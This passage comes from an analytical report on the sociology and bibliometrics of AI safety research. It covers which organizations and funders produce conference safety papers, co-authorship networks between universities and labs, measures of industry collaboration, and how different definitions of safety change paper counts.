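The 48 papers are roughly a quarter of the approximately 185 that Kidd attributed to the program. The rest may have appeared only as preprints, at workshops or at other conferences, and the tracker may have credited some to another organization. The number is also small relative to the program's current size, with 87 fellows and over 50 mentors in the winter program alone (MATS, 2026). The fellows presented their projects in late March, probably too late for most of the resulting papers to appear at the 2026 conferences in the tracker.

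The tracker supports Kidd's view of fellowship programs within the dedicated safety community, since no listed organization led more papers than MATS. But MATS led only 2% of the safety papers in the whole set, though other programs would raise the total share led by fellowships. The developers also track SPAR, which pairs people with mentors for part-time research, and Anthropic Fellows, which a frontier lab runs. If they credit the Anthropic fellows' papers to the program instead of the company, Anthropic's total as primary organization will be too low.

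Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic produced at most about 10% of the 2,283 papers, counting every paper with at least one author at a lab. The three labs' counts add up to 232, and the true total is lower if some papers have authors at more than one of them. The developers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations with listed organizations. Correcting for this would raise the limit to about 11%.

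AI companies helped write a small minority of the safety papers at these conferences. This doesn't fit well with Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, which argues that AI companies, instead of academia, increasingly do the work of making models safe. The companies may well do a growing amount of safety work that they never submit to a conference.

### Philanthropic funders

Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 safety papers, about 5% of all the papers and 20% of those with a link. The next most common philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives grants to people and projects in the effective altruist community, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, with 8.

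These numbers count acknowledgments, not how much money each funder gave. A grant that paid for a whole project counts the same as one that paid for a student's computing time, and a funder isn't counted if an author forgets to thank it. Riedel and Deibel had the same problem in 2020 with a charity that didn't require acknowledgment. The published totals also cover only philanthropies, so they don't show how many university papers were partly funded by companies or governments.

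Open Philanthropy has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving, and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* credits it under the new name. If the developers searched only for the old name, they would have missed some of its grants in 2026 papers.

Funding alone can count as a link. If a professor and two students at a university wrote a paper with an Open Philanthropy grant and no other outside help, the paper would count among the 600.

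### The falling share of dedicated organizations

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a listed organization or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The share fell from 56% to 16% while the number of linked papers rose 30-fold. Papers without a link increased faster, from 4 to 804, and account for about 85% of the growth in safety papers.

The 2019 figure is a weak starting point, because one paper more or less would have changed it by 11 percentage points. But the totals allow an estimate of the share for 2020 to 2025. If about 600 papers had a link, and 155 of them are from 2019 and 2026, about 445 are from the years in between.

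| Years | Safety papers searched | Papers with a link | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| 2020–2025 | 1,320 | about 445 | about 34% |
| 2026 | 954 | 150 | 16% |

In 2026 the share was only about half its average for the previous six years, though the developers describe it as "slightly shrinking". The comparison with the six-year average is much stronger than the one with 2019 because it is based on over a thousand papers.

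Missed affiliations are unlikely to explain the fall. If the 150 linked papers found in 2026 are only 90% of the true number, the total is about 167, which would raise that year's share to 17.5%. If all 45 papers that the developers couldn't retrieve also had a link, the share would still be only 21%. For the share to have stayed at 34%, the search would have had to miss about 170 linked papers, more than the 150 it found.

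An outdated list could have missed some of these, since it might not include organizations founded in 2025. Such lists also depend heavily on what their makers choose to include. For example, a commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a study of safety organizations and their staff, asked why its list of non-technical organizations included Google DeepMind but not other companies with safety or governance teams, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The reply was that more frontier labs would be added.

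Changes in machine learning are a more serious complication. A university team might have studied attacks on image classifiers in 2019 and attacks on chatbots in 2026. A classifier that checks for frontier systems would be more likely to label the second project as safety, even though the team's aims had not changed. Some of the growth outside the dedicated organizations could come from researchers like these, who moved to language models when the field did.

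The scores for how central safety is to each paper could help test this. If dedicated organizations have kept their share of the highest-scoring papers, much of the growth elsewhere is in work only loosely related to safety. If their share of these papers has fallen too, more outside researchers have probably taken up safety as a main concern. The developers have released the data needed for this comparison.

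The trend is consistent with early signs in the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database. The tracker is better evidence of the trend because its developers started from all the papers the conferences had accepted.

### Who wrote the other 84%

For 84% of the 2026 papers, the developers found no link to a listed organization or funder in the places they looked. Universities probably wrote most of these papers, but the lack of a link doesn't prove it.

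Some of the 804 papers must have company authors. The only companies in the developers' main results are Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. There would be little reason to include Alibaba, Tencent or Huawei in a list of safety organizations, but these companies publish a great deal with universities. Yamauchi and Katsurai found 1,919 joint papers by universities and companies at AAAI and IJCAI between 2010 and 2023, on all AI subjects. Microsoft's research center in Asia took part in 612 of them, Alibaba in 544, Microsoft's other researchers in 407, Tencent in 203 and Google in only 57. A search limited to the leading American frontier labs would have missed nearly all the company involvement at those conferences.

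The shares that Maganur and Kejriwal found for AI preprints from 2025 give a rough idea of the possible effect. Of the preprints they could classify, 65% had only academic authors, 26% had authors from both sectors, and about 9% had only industry authors. If the 804 papers followed the same pattern, about 523 would be purely academic, 209 joint and 72 from companies alone. The purely academic papers would then make up 55% of the 954, not 84%. This estimate probably overstates the companies' involvement, because the developers had already separated out the papers by the labs on their list.

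Some of the 150 linked papers probably have university authors too. Many of Mila's researchers are professors and students at universities in Montreal, fellows often have a university affiliation, and some papers may be linked only because of a grant. If 91% of the unlinked papers had at least one university author, as the same pattern implies, and half of the linked ones did, the total would be about 807 of the 954 papers, or 85%. That is almost the same number as before, but this one counts every paper with a university author, including those that companies and nonprofits helped to write.

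A paper without a link could also come from experienced safety researchers, so the lack of a link doesn't support the developers' conclusion that most of the growth comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety community. A university group could work on alignment full-time with government money and still have no link if its name isn't on the list. Carnegie Mellon and Tsinghua, which lead the Emerging Technology Observatory's ranking, could have several such groups. A Mila paper, however, counts as linked even if its authors had never worked on safety before.

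### Safety research outside the three conferences

The tracker leaves out preprints that no conference accepted, workshop papers, reports and forum posts. Its developers call this an important limitation and say that the data show how safety is becoming part of mainstream machine learning, not the state of the whole safety field.

A lot of research is missing for this reason. Riedel and Deibel found 92 technical safety papers from 2019 and 82 from 2020, compared with 9 and 26 in the tracker. They used a different rule for choosing papers, but that alone can't explain so wide a gap. Most conference submissions are also rejected or withdrawn. ICLR accepted 27.4% of its 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. Researchers can still post the rest online, where others may read and use it. Workshop papers are another large omission. Mila alone had dozens at ICML 2026, in addition to its 82 papers at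 the main conference.

Leaving out informal work probably favors universities over labs and nonprofits, which rely more on posts and reports. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) describes how alignment researchers share ideas through many media besides papers because it is faster.

The ranking of the three frontier labs changes when a list includes less formal work. Anthropic is last of the three in the tracker but first in Arb Research's review, which includes both papers and blog posts and lists 21 items for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind and 13 for OpenAI. The review covers a single year and its editors chose what to include, so these numbers are not a proper count of each lab's output. Still, the reversal is what one would expect if Anthropic publishes more of its safety research outside conferences.

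Informal work is difficult to add. Even Arb Research leaves out private documents and social media, and its editors admit that they mostly capture work on problems already clear enough to write a paper about. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a database not limited to the three conferences, was released before its developer had found a good way to include forums and blogs. The tracker's developers suggest extending their search first to preprints, and possibly to posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

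## Papers written by universities and companies together

Other organizations led most of the Google DeepMind papers in the conference tracker, which suggests that the lab often works with outsiders. But *What holds AI safety together?*, a paper by social science students, mapped co-authorship on 200 safety papers and described the frontier labs as "surprisingly insular". Universities were at the center of the network. The difference may come partly from the papers the students chose and partly from how they measured centrality.

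### How the students chose 200 papers

The students began with landmark papers. They added others by following X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and by searching Google Scholar for prominent researchers. They then checked the collection against four reading lists: LessWrong's selection of its best posts on AI safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's recommended materials, the syllabus for Boaz Barak's AI safety course at Harvard, and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks.

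The 200 papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. That is about nine authors per paper, but the true average must be higher because some people, each counted once, wrote several. Maganur and Kejriwal found an average of 4.4 authors on AI preprints from 2021 and 5.5 on those from 2025. Preprints written entirely at companies had more, averaging 8.0 in 2024.

The students' selection therefore favors papers by large teams, and probably also by famous institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind have the most papers in the collection, but this is weak evidence about how much safety research they produce.

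### Authors who connect the network

In the students' network of people, a link joins every two authors who wrote a paper together. The strength of the link depends on n, the number of authors on the paper:

link strength from one paper = 1 ÷ √(n − 1)

The link between two authors has a strength of 1 if they wrote the paper without anyone else, and 0.5 if the paper has five authors. The formula reduces the influence of long author lists but doesn't remove it. On a paper with 101 authors, each link has a strength of 0.1, but each author has 100 links, for a total strength of 10.

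The students ranked people by betweenness centrality, or how often they lie on the shortest path between two others. A researcher who writes a paper with colleagues at a lab, then moves to a university and writes another there, will lie on many of the shortest paths between the two groups. Over 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network, although academic and company authors form distinct clusters within it.

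Authors with different affiliations on different papers make up under 10% of all authors but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. Only a minority of them were graduate students who published at a university and then joined a company or nonprofit. The students who did the analysis say these authors are overrepresented wherever the cutoff is set.

These percentages can't both be right if a full quarter of the 1,815 authors are above the 75th percentile. That would be about 454 people, and 60% of them would be 272, but fewer than 182 people have several affiliations. The likely explanation is that most authors tie at zero. Someone with only one paper in the collection has a betweenness of zero, because all of that person's co-authors are also directly linked to each other. If more than three quarters of the authors scored zero, fewer than a quarter would be above the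 75th percentile. To fit the students' percentages, that group can have no more than about 300 members, or 17% of the authors.

The zeros also make the finding less impressive. An author needs at least two papers to list different affiliations on different papers, and at least two to score above zero. People with several papers would therefore be overrepresented both among those who moved and among those who scored above zero, even if changing jobs had no effect on centrality. The students don't report a fairer test, which would compare people who had moved with people who had written the same number of papers but hadn't moved.

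### Whether the labs are insular

The students also drew a network of institutions. If a paper has a authors from one institution and b from another, the link between the two gets a strength of

ln(1 + a × b)

For a paper with five authors from each of two institutions, this is ln(26), or about 3.3. If nine of the ten authors came from one institution, it would be ln(10), or about 2.3.

The students ranked the institutions by eigenvector centrality, which gives an institution a high score if it has strong links to others that also have high scores. Elite universities hold most of the top places. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind rank much lower, and the students infer that these labs do more of their work internally than universities and nonprofits do.

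That inference is reasonable, but large collaborations could also explain the result, because a paper by two institutions creates one link and a paper by ten creates 45. A university that took part in a few very large collaborations could outrank a lab that had written many papers with one partner at a time. The students could measure insularity more directly by using their data to calculate the share of each lab's papers that have an outside co-author.

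Their network also has an assortativity of 0.087, on a scale where 1 means institutions work only with others of the same type and 0 means type makes no difference. Companies, universities and nonprofits therefore seem to have only a slight preference for their own kind. The labs could still be insular, writing many papers alone and choosing universities as partners for the rest. A paper written entirely within one lab creates no links between institutions, so it doesn't affect the measure.

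### Objections to the corpus

Several LessWrong commenters thought 200 papers were too few. Kidd estimated that adding the papers listed by MATS and similar programs would bring the total to between 400 and 500, and suggested also collecting papers from the websites of other safety organizations. Another commenter advised the students to be less selective about topic and quality and see how much the results changed. A third wanted them to state plainly that they had selected what a particular community regards as canonical, and pointed out that about 5,000 papers cite one of the 200, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

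The students replied that every hand-picked sample reflects someone's opinion, so they had asked for feedback. They agreed that a larger, less selective collection would be an important check and planned to try one eventually. They had considered numerical criteria from the start but feared that keywords would distort the results in such a fragmented field.

As the students conceded in their reply to Kidd, some fellows may list their universities instead of their fellowships, which would make universities look too central. Correcting this would lower the universities' scores but would do little to make the labs look less insular. For example, if a fellow who lists Berkeley writes a paper with a mentor at Anthropic, the paper links Berkeley to Anthropic. If the fellow listed MATS instead, the paper would link MATS to Anthropic, and Anthropic would still have one outside partner. Adding the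 missing fellowship papers could do more to make the labs look less insular, since every paper with a mentor at a lab would give that lab another outside link.

The students promised to publish updated networks after a month of feedback, but they don't seem to have done so. The closest thing to a follow-up is *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, the abstract of a talk scheduled for a sociology conference in August 2026. It describes the network as one of three related studies, alongside analyses of safety experiments and job advertisements, and repeats the conclusion that people with "hybrid credentials" connect universities and companies, but it gives no new figures.

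The project's main idea, that AI safety is a "trading zone" between sectors, predates the published network. According to Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025), Gil Eyal and Anna Thieser were already describing the field this way in March 2025, based on 168 job postings. The network is consistent with that idea, but a network of any field in which people move between universities and companies might be too. The students acknowledged that they needed a comparison and considered using research on AI capabilities or on blockchains.

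### Joint papers in AI research generally

Data on AI research in general provide a partial comparison. None of the figures in the rest of this section are specific to safety. Maganur and Kejriwal counted AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 by whether their authors worked at universities, companies or both. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

| Year | Academic only | Industry only | Mixed | Unknown | Mixed share of classified papers | Mixed share after reassignment |
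|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,241 | 729 | 2,528 | 4,021 | 30% | 27% |
| 2022 | 6,358 | 822 | 3,186 | 4,438 | 31% | 27% |
| 2023 | 9,784 | 1,219 | 4,623 | 6,221 | 30% | 25% |
| 2024 | 15,027 | 1,902 | 6,412 | 9,720 | 27% | 25% |
| 2025 | 18,335 | 2,594 | 7,441 | 16,462 | 26% | 28% |

Maganur and Kejriwal divided each year's unknown papers among the categories in the proportions they had found in that year's hand-checked sample of 50. For 2025, this added about 4,939 papers to the mixed category, raising its total to 12,380.

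The number of joint papers grew greatly, but it is unclear whether their share rose or fell. Among papers with a known classification, the share fell after 2022. When the unknown papers are reassigned, it fell until 2023 and then recovered. The recovery in 2025 depends on very few papers. If 10 of the 50 papers inspected for that year had been joint instead of 15, the share after reassignment would have been 24%, the lowest of the five years.

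A more stable result is that, in every year, 72% to 77% of the preprints with a company author also had an academic author after reassignment. Companies in AI generally publish with universities more often than they publish alone. If Anthropic and OpenAI really are insular, they differ from most companies that publish AI research. This doesn't mean that most university papers involve a company, because universities write many more papers than companies do.

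### The Normalized Collaboration Index

Larger teams are more likely to include people from both sectors, and teams have been growing. Maganur and Kejriwal therefore compared the share of mixed papers with the share they would expect if authors teamed up at random. They call the result the Normalized Collaboration Index (NCI):

NCI = actual share of mixed papers ÷ expected share of mixed papers

An index of 1 means academics and company researchers write papers together as often as they would if co-authors were chosen at random. A lower value means they do so less often.

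To find the expected share, Maganur and Kejriwal first estimated what fraction of all authors are academic (p_A) and what fraction work in industry (p_I). For mixed papers, they assumed that half of the authors came from each. They then calculated the chance that a randomly assembled team of k authors would include both. Since their two fractions add up to 1, the formula simplifies to

chance of a mixed paper = 1 − p_A^k − p_I^k

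The second term is the chance that everyone is an academic, and the third is the chance that everyone works in industry. Averaging the result over a month's papers gives that month's expected share.

The published counts and team sizes imply that about 72% of authors were academic and 28% worked in industry. If authors teamed up at random, the chance that a two-author paper had a mixed team would be 1 − 0.72² − 0.28², or about 40%. With five authors, it would be about 80%.

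The index was mostly between 0.23 and 0.37, with no sustained upward trend. Maganur and Kejriwal disregard December 2025, when it dropped to 0.006 because they found only 12 mixed papers among more than 3,000. They also calculated the index for three subfields. The median was 0.29 for computational linguistics, 0.27 for machine learning and 0.21 for human–computer interaction. Only human–computer interaction showed a significant rise over time.

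Reassigning the unknown papers raised the index to between about 0.33 and 0.47. The original version included every unknown paper in the month's total but never counted any as mixed, which made the measured share of mixed papers too low. In 2025, mixed papers were 17% of all papers before reassignment and 28% afterwards. If random mixing would make 70% of papers mixed, the index for that year would rise from 0.24 to 0.39.

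The assumed share of company authors on mixed papers probably matters too. If companies supplied only a quarter of the authors on these papers, they would employ about 20% of all authors instead of 28%. The chance of a five-author team being mixed would fall from 80% to 67%, and the index for five-author papers would be about a fifth higher.

Maganur and Kejriwal interpret the low values as a sign of an institutional divide and suggest that the cost of computing power is a likely cause. But random mixing is an unrealistic standard, because people usually write papers with colleagues at their own institution. The index should therefore be below 1 whether or not there is a barrier between universities and companies. If universities were sorted into two groups by the first letter of their names, papers with authors from both groups would almost certainly be rarer than random mixing predicts,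 but this wouldn't be evidence of a divide between the groups.

The trend in the share of papers with both university and company authors is more informative than its level. Average team size grew by about a quarter between 2021 and 2025, which should have made these papers more common, but their share hardly changed. Calculating the same index for safety papers and comparing it with the one for AI in general would show whether safety researchers collaborate across sectors unusually often.

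### Who leads joint papers

Yamauchi and Katsurai found that academics were first authors on half of the joint papers at AAAI and IJCAI in 2010, and on roughly 80% since 2012. The number of joint papers led by companies barely increased before 2017, then grew until 2021 and has fallen since.

First authors' affiliations suggest that academics do most of the work on joint papers, but they don't show where the work happened. A doctoral student who spends the summer at a company may use its computers and data but still list a university. A fellow in a safety program may also list a university.

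Yamauchi and Katsurai also tested whether joint papers cover different subjects from papers without company authors. They trained a language model to tell the two groups apart by their abstracts. On a balanced set, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 49% for random guessing. Joint papers at these conferences apparently covered much the same subjects as other academic papers. This may not be true of safety research, since Strauss and colleagues found that companies and universities concentrated on different parts of the field.

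Joint papers were 9% of all papers at the two conferences between 2010 and 2023, far below their share of recent preprints. Papers written only by companies were about 1%. The share of joint papers began to rise around 2017 or 2018, peaked around 2020 or 2021, and then declined.

Other studies disagree about the recent trend. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024, also reports a decline in the share of empirical papers with at least one industry author. But *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that the share of papers involving collaboration with industry rose in most of the five subfields it examines, and rose rapidly in computer vision between 2020 and 2024.

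Venues attract different companies, which could explain the disagreement. In machine learning, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* counts 348 collaborations with Google and lists no Chinese company among the top 15 partners. At AAAI and IJCAI, Google had 57 joint papers, and eight of the ten academic institutions with the most joint papers were Chinese. The safety counts don't include yearly figures for joint papers, so they don't show whether the share of safety research that universities and companies write together has grown.

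### Company money behind university papers

A paper can depend on a company even if none of its authors work for one. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* measures one form of this, company funding, using the funding information that Scopus takes from papers' acknowledgments. The researchers collected 78,333 funder names and classified 3,136 as companies. One person reviewed the most common names, and a program compared the rest with a list of known companies.

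Companies funded 0.6% of the papers at leading AI conferences in 1998, 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, companies funded about 10% of papers, public bodies and nonprofits funded 51%, and the remaining 39% named no funder. The researchers suggest that large companies have moved some of their work from conferences to preprint servers and their own websites, which would also help explain the decline in joint papers at AAAI and IJCAI.

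Many company-funded papers presumably have company authors too, so it would be a mistake to add this 10% to the share of joint papers. Correcting an affiliation count requires the number of papers that had company funding but only university authors, which the study does not report.

Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. The study also reports that 12% of company-funded papers had high citation impact, against 4% and 2% for the other groups, but these percentages are misleading. They equal each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each:

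| Funding | Papers | Median citations | h5-index | h5-index ÷ papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 570 | 12% |
| Public or nonprofit | 25,190 | 44 | 893 | 4% |
| None named | 19,820 | 10 | 380 | 2% |

The threshold for high impact is therefore 570 citations for company-funded papers, 893 for papers with other funding, and 380 for papers with none. Dividing the h5-index by the number of papers also favors small groups, because the index normally grows more slowly than the number of papers. Median citation counts are better evidence, and they still show that company-funded papers receive about twice as many citations as papers with other funding. However, funding explains only about 2% of the variation in citations between individual papers. The study reports 13.3% because it uses the correlation of 0.133 without squaring it.

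The claim about insularity is weaker than the study's title suggests. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than the average across the three groups. But the other two groups had an even stronger tendency to cite papers from their own group, so company-funded research was the least insular of the three by this measure. The papers it cited were slightly newer, with an average age of 4.8 years, compared with 4.9 for those cited by papers with other funding and about 5 for those cited by papers with none.

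Acknowledgments give only a lower limit on companies' involvement. Authors may forget a funder or choose not to name one, and companies also help by providing models, data and computing power. Such help could be especially common in safety research, since outsiders often need a lab's cooperation to study its models closely.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that many papers in another field omit their ties to industry. Only one in five disclosed a tie, but the researchers found ties for half of the papers. When they also counted the ties of reviewers and editors, only about one paper in five seemed independent of industry. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that researchers with funding from technology companies regularly fail to disclose it, and notes that Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who received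 its grants or fellowships. However, a past grant may be unrelated to a particular paper, so these results don't mean that companies paid for half of the research.

Even a lower limit on company funding is unavailable for safety papers, because the conference tracker's published totals leave out company funders. The tracker's developers could find a lower limit by searching the papers' acknowledgments for company names.

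### Marking references by industry affiliation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reviews evidence on the risks of advanced AI and was written with guidance from over 100 experts. To flag industry ties, it marks a reference with an asterisk if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors were affiliated with such a company.

The second condition is a version of majority-of-authors crediting, so most joint papers led by universities have no asterisk. The hypothetical paper with one lab author in four would get an asterisk only if the lab had published it. Funding doesn't count, so a university paper looks the same in the reference list whether a company or a government paid for it.

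The marking also seems to have gaps. The reference for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, has no asterisk, although Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs developed the system. Bengio and colleagues don't state how many references they marked, but the total would be a poor estimate of companies' share of safety research, because many of the marked references are system cards, product pages and reports on new models.

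## The same papers under two definitions of safety

Researchers disagree about which papers are about safety, so even complete records of authors' employers and funders wouldn't settle how much safety research comes from universities. In a study of conference papers, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used a broad definition and found 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics. Silva and Serena Oduro also studied conference papers but used a narrow definition, and found that 2,182 of 69,290 were about safety. They also checked how their rules would classify 4,317 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled.

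### Two sets of rules

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 to measure how far apart the safety and ethics communities are. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to screen the titles and abstracts of the matches and keep those mainly about one of the two fields. Their instructions to the model define AI safety as technical work to make advanced AI systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended. The paper's abstract describes safety more narrowly, in terms of deceptive systems and existential risk.

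Silva and Oduro sorted every paper from ten conferences into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. Their safety class covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. In a first pass, a language model labelled 3,172 papers as safety, keeping doubtful papers in either the safety or ethics class. A second pass removed papers where safety was only a side issue, leaving 2,182.

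| Subject | Roytburg and Miller | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | Safety | Safety for language models and AI agents, reliability for narrow vision models |
| Explainability and interpretability | Safety | Safety if the work gives general insight into how models reason, ethics if the explanations are for people affected by a decision, otherwise reliability |
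| Privacy | Ethics | Ethics, except that attacks that extract data from language models are safety |
| Social bias | Ethics | Ethics, unless the paper treats it mainly as a safety problem of frontier models |

The narrow definition restricts the kind of system a paper can study more than the subject it can cover. Interpretability is still the largest topic in the narrow class, with 761 papers (35%), and these papers qualify even if the researchers worked on toy models.

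The conference tracker, published as *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, has four classes with nearly the same names as Silva and Oduro's, and all 17 of its safety subjects are among their 19. Silva and Oduro don't cite the tracker, so the two rubrics may have a common source. Whatever the reason for the overlap, similar results from the two projects are weaker confirmation than if the categories were independent.

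### Comparing the labels

Of the 6,442 papers, 5,446 came from conferences that Silva and Oduro also covered. They found 4,317 of these (79%) in their own collection by matching title, conference and year. Each row in the table below is a label from the broad study, and the last four columns show how the narrow study's rules classify the same papers. The combined row is calculated from the two rows above it.

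| Broad label | Papers | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% | 9.6% |
| Explainability | 344 | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% | 18.3% |
| Safety and explainability combined | 2,226 | 26% | 33% | 30% | 11% |
| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% | 81.1% |

The combined row is the fairest comparison, because Roytburg and Miller treat explainability as part of safety. The percentages imply that about 514 of the safety papers and 66 of the explainability papers meet the narrow definition:

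(514 + 66) ÷ (1,882 + 344) = 580 ÷ 2,226 = 26%

The two studies therefore disagree on about three quarters of the papers that one of them classifies as safety, but they mostly agree on ethics papers.

The 26% probably overestimates the share of papers that would survive the whole narrow procedure, because the comparison uses the lenient first pass. Across all ten conferences, 68.8% of first-pass safety papers survived the second pass. If the same proportion of the 580 did, about 400 would remain, or 18% of the 2,226.

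Different definitions explain only part of the gap. Silva and Oduro put about 736 of the 2,226 papers in their reliability class, which they created for work that would count as safety under a broad definition. Including that class raises the overlap from 580 papers to 1,316, or 59%. They classified most of the rest as general machine learning. According to Silva and Oduro, these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, where an algorithm avoids choices it has little data about. The broad study's filters may have included some of them by mistake, and others may be borderline cases that the two language models classified differently.

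The broad study also left out many papers that meet the narrow definition. Silva and Oduro's first pass labeled 3,172 papers as safety, but only about 678 of them are in the matched set, including 98 that Roytburg and Miller had labeled as ethics. Roytburg and Miller downloaded their data in October 2025, too early to include the 10,423 papers that NeurIPS, ICML and EMNLP (a language-processing conference) accepted that year. Even if a tenth of those were about safety, the download date would leave about 1,450 missing papers unexplained. The 1,129 papers that Silva and Oduro couldn't match are too few to account for them all.

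The keywords are a likely cause. In a test, the keywords matched 91% of 75 known safety papers, but Roytburg and Miller drew those papers from the same surveys that supplied the keywords, so the test was easier than a search of the whole literature. The filters may also have worked differently across conferences. The language model kept 602 of the 613 ICLR papers that passed the keyword search (98%), but only 1,038 of 1,970 from NeurIPS (53%).

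### How far the labels can be trusted

Silva and Oduro tested their labels by giving samples of papers to a second language model with the same instructions. They report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts the rate of agreement for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The first two rows below come from their test. The last two are calculated from the matched papers, with explainability counted as safety in the broad study.

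| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, same rules: which of the four classes | 95% | 0.85 |
| Two models, same rules: whether safety or ethics is more than a side issue | 85% | 0.46 |
| Two studies, different rules: ethics or not | 85% | 0.70 |
| Two studies, different rules: safety or not | 60% | 0.21 |

Replacing the model changed the class of few papers, but replacing the rules and filters greatly changed which papers counted as safety. The last two rows somewhat exaggerate the disagreement because they omit the tens of thousands of papers that both studies would exclude.

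The 0.46 in the second row is low partly because most papers pass the test of treating safety as more than a side issue, so two models would often agree by chance. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this label is still the weakest, and the total of 2,182 depends on it.

Two models can agree and both be wrong, so one of the two researchers read the titles and abstracts for the 131 labels on which the models disagreed. The researcher sided with the study's model on 96 (73%). On the first pass, though, the researcher sided with it in only 12 of 30 cases, and all 18 of its errors were papers it should have dropped. This is another reason to think 580 is too high. Nobody checked for cases in which both models made the same mistake, and no second person repeated the labeling.

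Roytburg and Miller checked 120 of their language model's decisions and report a kappa of 0.925 between the two human annotators. But they also say that the annotators agreed on 111 of the 120 examples, which is exactly 0.925. The figure must be the plain rate of agreement, so the true kappa is unknown and probably lower. In the version published in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, they acknowledge that dividing up the two fields differently could change their results.

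### What the definition can do to a company share

Neither study reports how many of its papers came from companies, universities or nonprofits. An invented example shows how much the choice of definition could matter:

broad share = s × n + (1 − s) × r

- s is the fraction of broadly defined safety papers that also meet the narrow definition.
- n is the companies' share of the papers that meet it.
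- r is the companies' share of the rest.

Suppose that companies led 30% of the 580 papers and 10% of the other 1,646. Their share would be 30% under the narrow definition and 15% under the broad one:

0.26 × 30% + 0.74 × 10% = 15%

If companies instead led 10% of the 580 papers and 30% of the rest, their share would rise from 10% under the narrow definition to 25% under the broad one. A 30% share under the narrow definition would, by itself, be consistent with anywhere from 8% to 82% under the broad one.

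The first version of the example is perhaps more realistic, since Strauss and colleagues found that companies were strongest in alignment and testing. Those categories were also broad, however.

A change in the mixture can also create a false trend. In Silva and Oduro's data, narrowly defined safety grew from 0.5% of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, so it is probably a growing part of any broad count. If s rose from 10% to 40% in the invented example, the companies' broad share would rise from 12% to 18%, even though they led the same proportion of each kind of paper as before.

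Roytburg and Miller have released their filtered data, and Silva and Oduro plan to release theirs. Another researcher could add affiliations from the conference papers and calculate sector shares under both definitions without much difficulty.

### Collaboration between safety and ethics researchers

A broad definition of safety sometimes includes ethics, which would change an estimate of where research originates less if the same people worked on both. To check whether they do, Roytburg and Miller built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in their collection, with a tie between any two who had written together. They report that 83.1% of ties joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers.

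The researchers assigned authors to camps by counting keywords. A paper with only safety keywords was "pure" safety, one with only ethics keywords was "pure" ethics, and the rest were mixed. They labeled each author the same way, using all of that author's papers. The test is crude because "testing" and "validation" are on the safety list, so a paper on racial bias that mentions validation would be mixed. By this method, 51% of the authors in the network were mixed.

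The 83.1% seems to ignore that third group. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties were with other ethics researchers. At those rates, for every 100 ties within safety, there would be 36 between safety and ethics and 77 within ethics. That puts 177 of 213 ties within a single field, which is 83.1% without counting a third group. They must have left out the mixed authors' ties or assigned each mixed author to one field, but they don't say which. If they left those ties out, the figure excludes the people most likely to connect the two fields.

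The separation is still probably real. With two groups of these sizes, only about 51% of ties would be within one group if people chose co-authors without regard to field. Other results in the paper are less convincing. Roytburg and Miller take the link between safety and ethics researchers to be fragile because the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between them, but the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the labels at random. Safety–ethics pairs were also slightly more likely than pairs within ethics to be within five steps of each other in the network (16.9% compared with 15.0%).

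Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. They may be right, but they didn't use author affiliations, so they can't say whether the two camps work at different institutions.

### Corpora selected by organization

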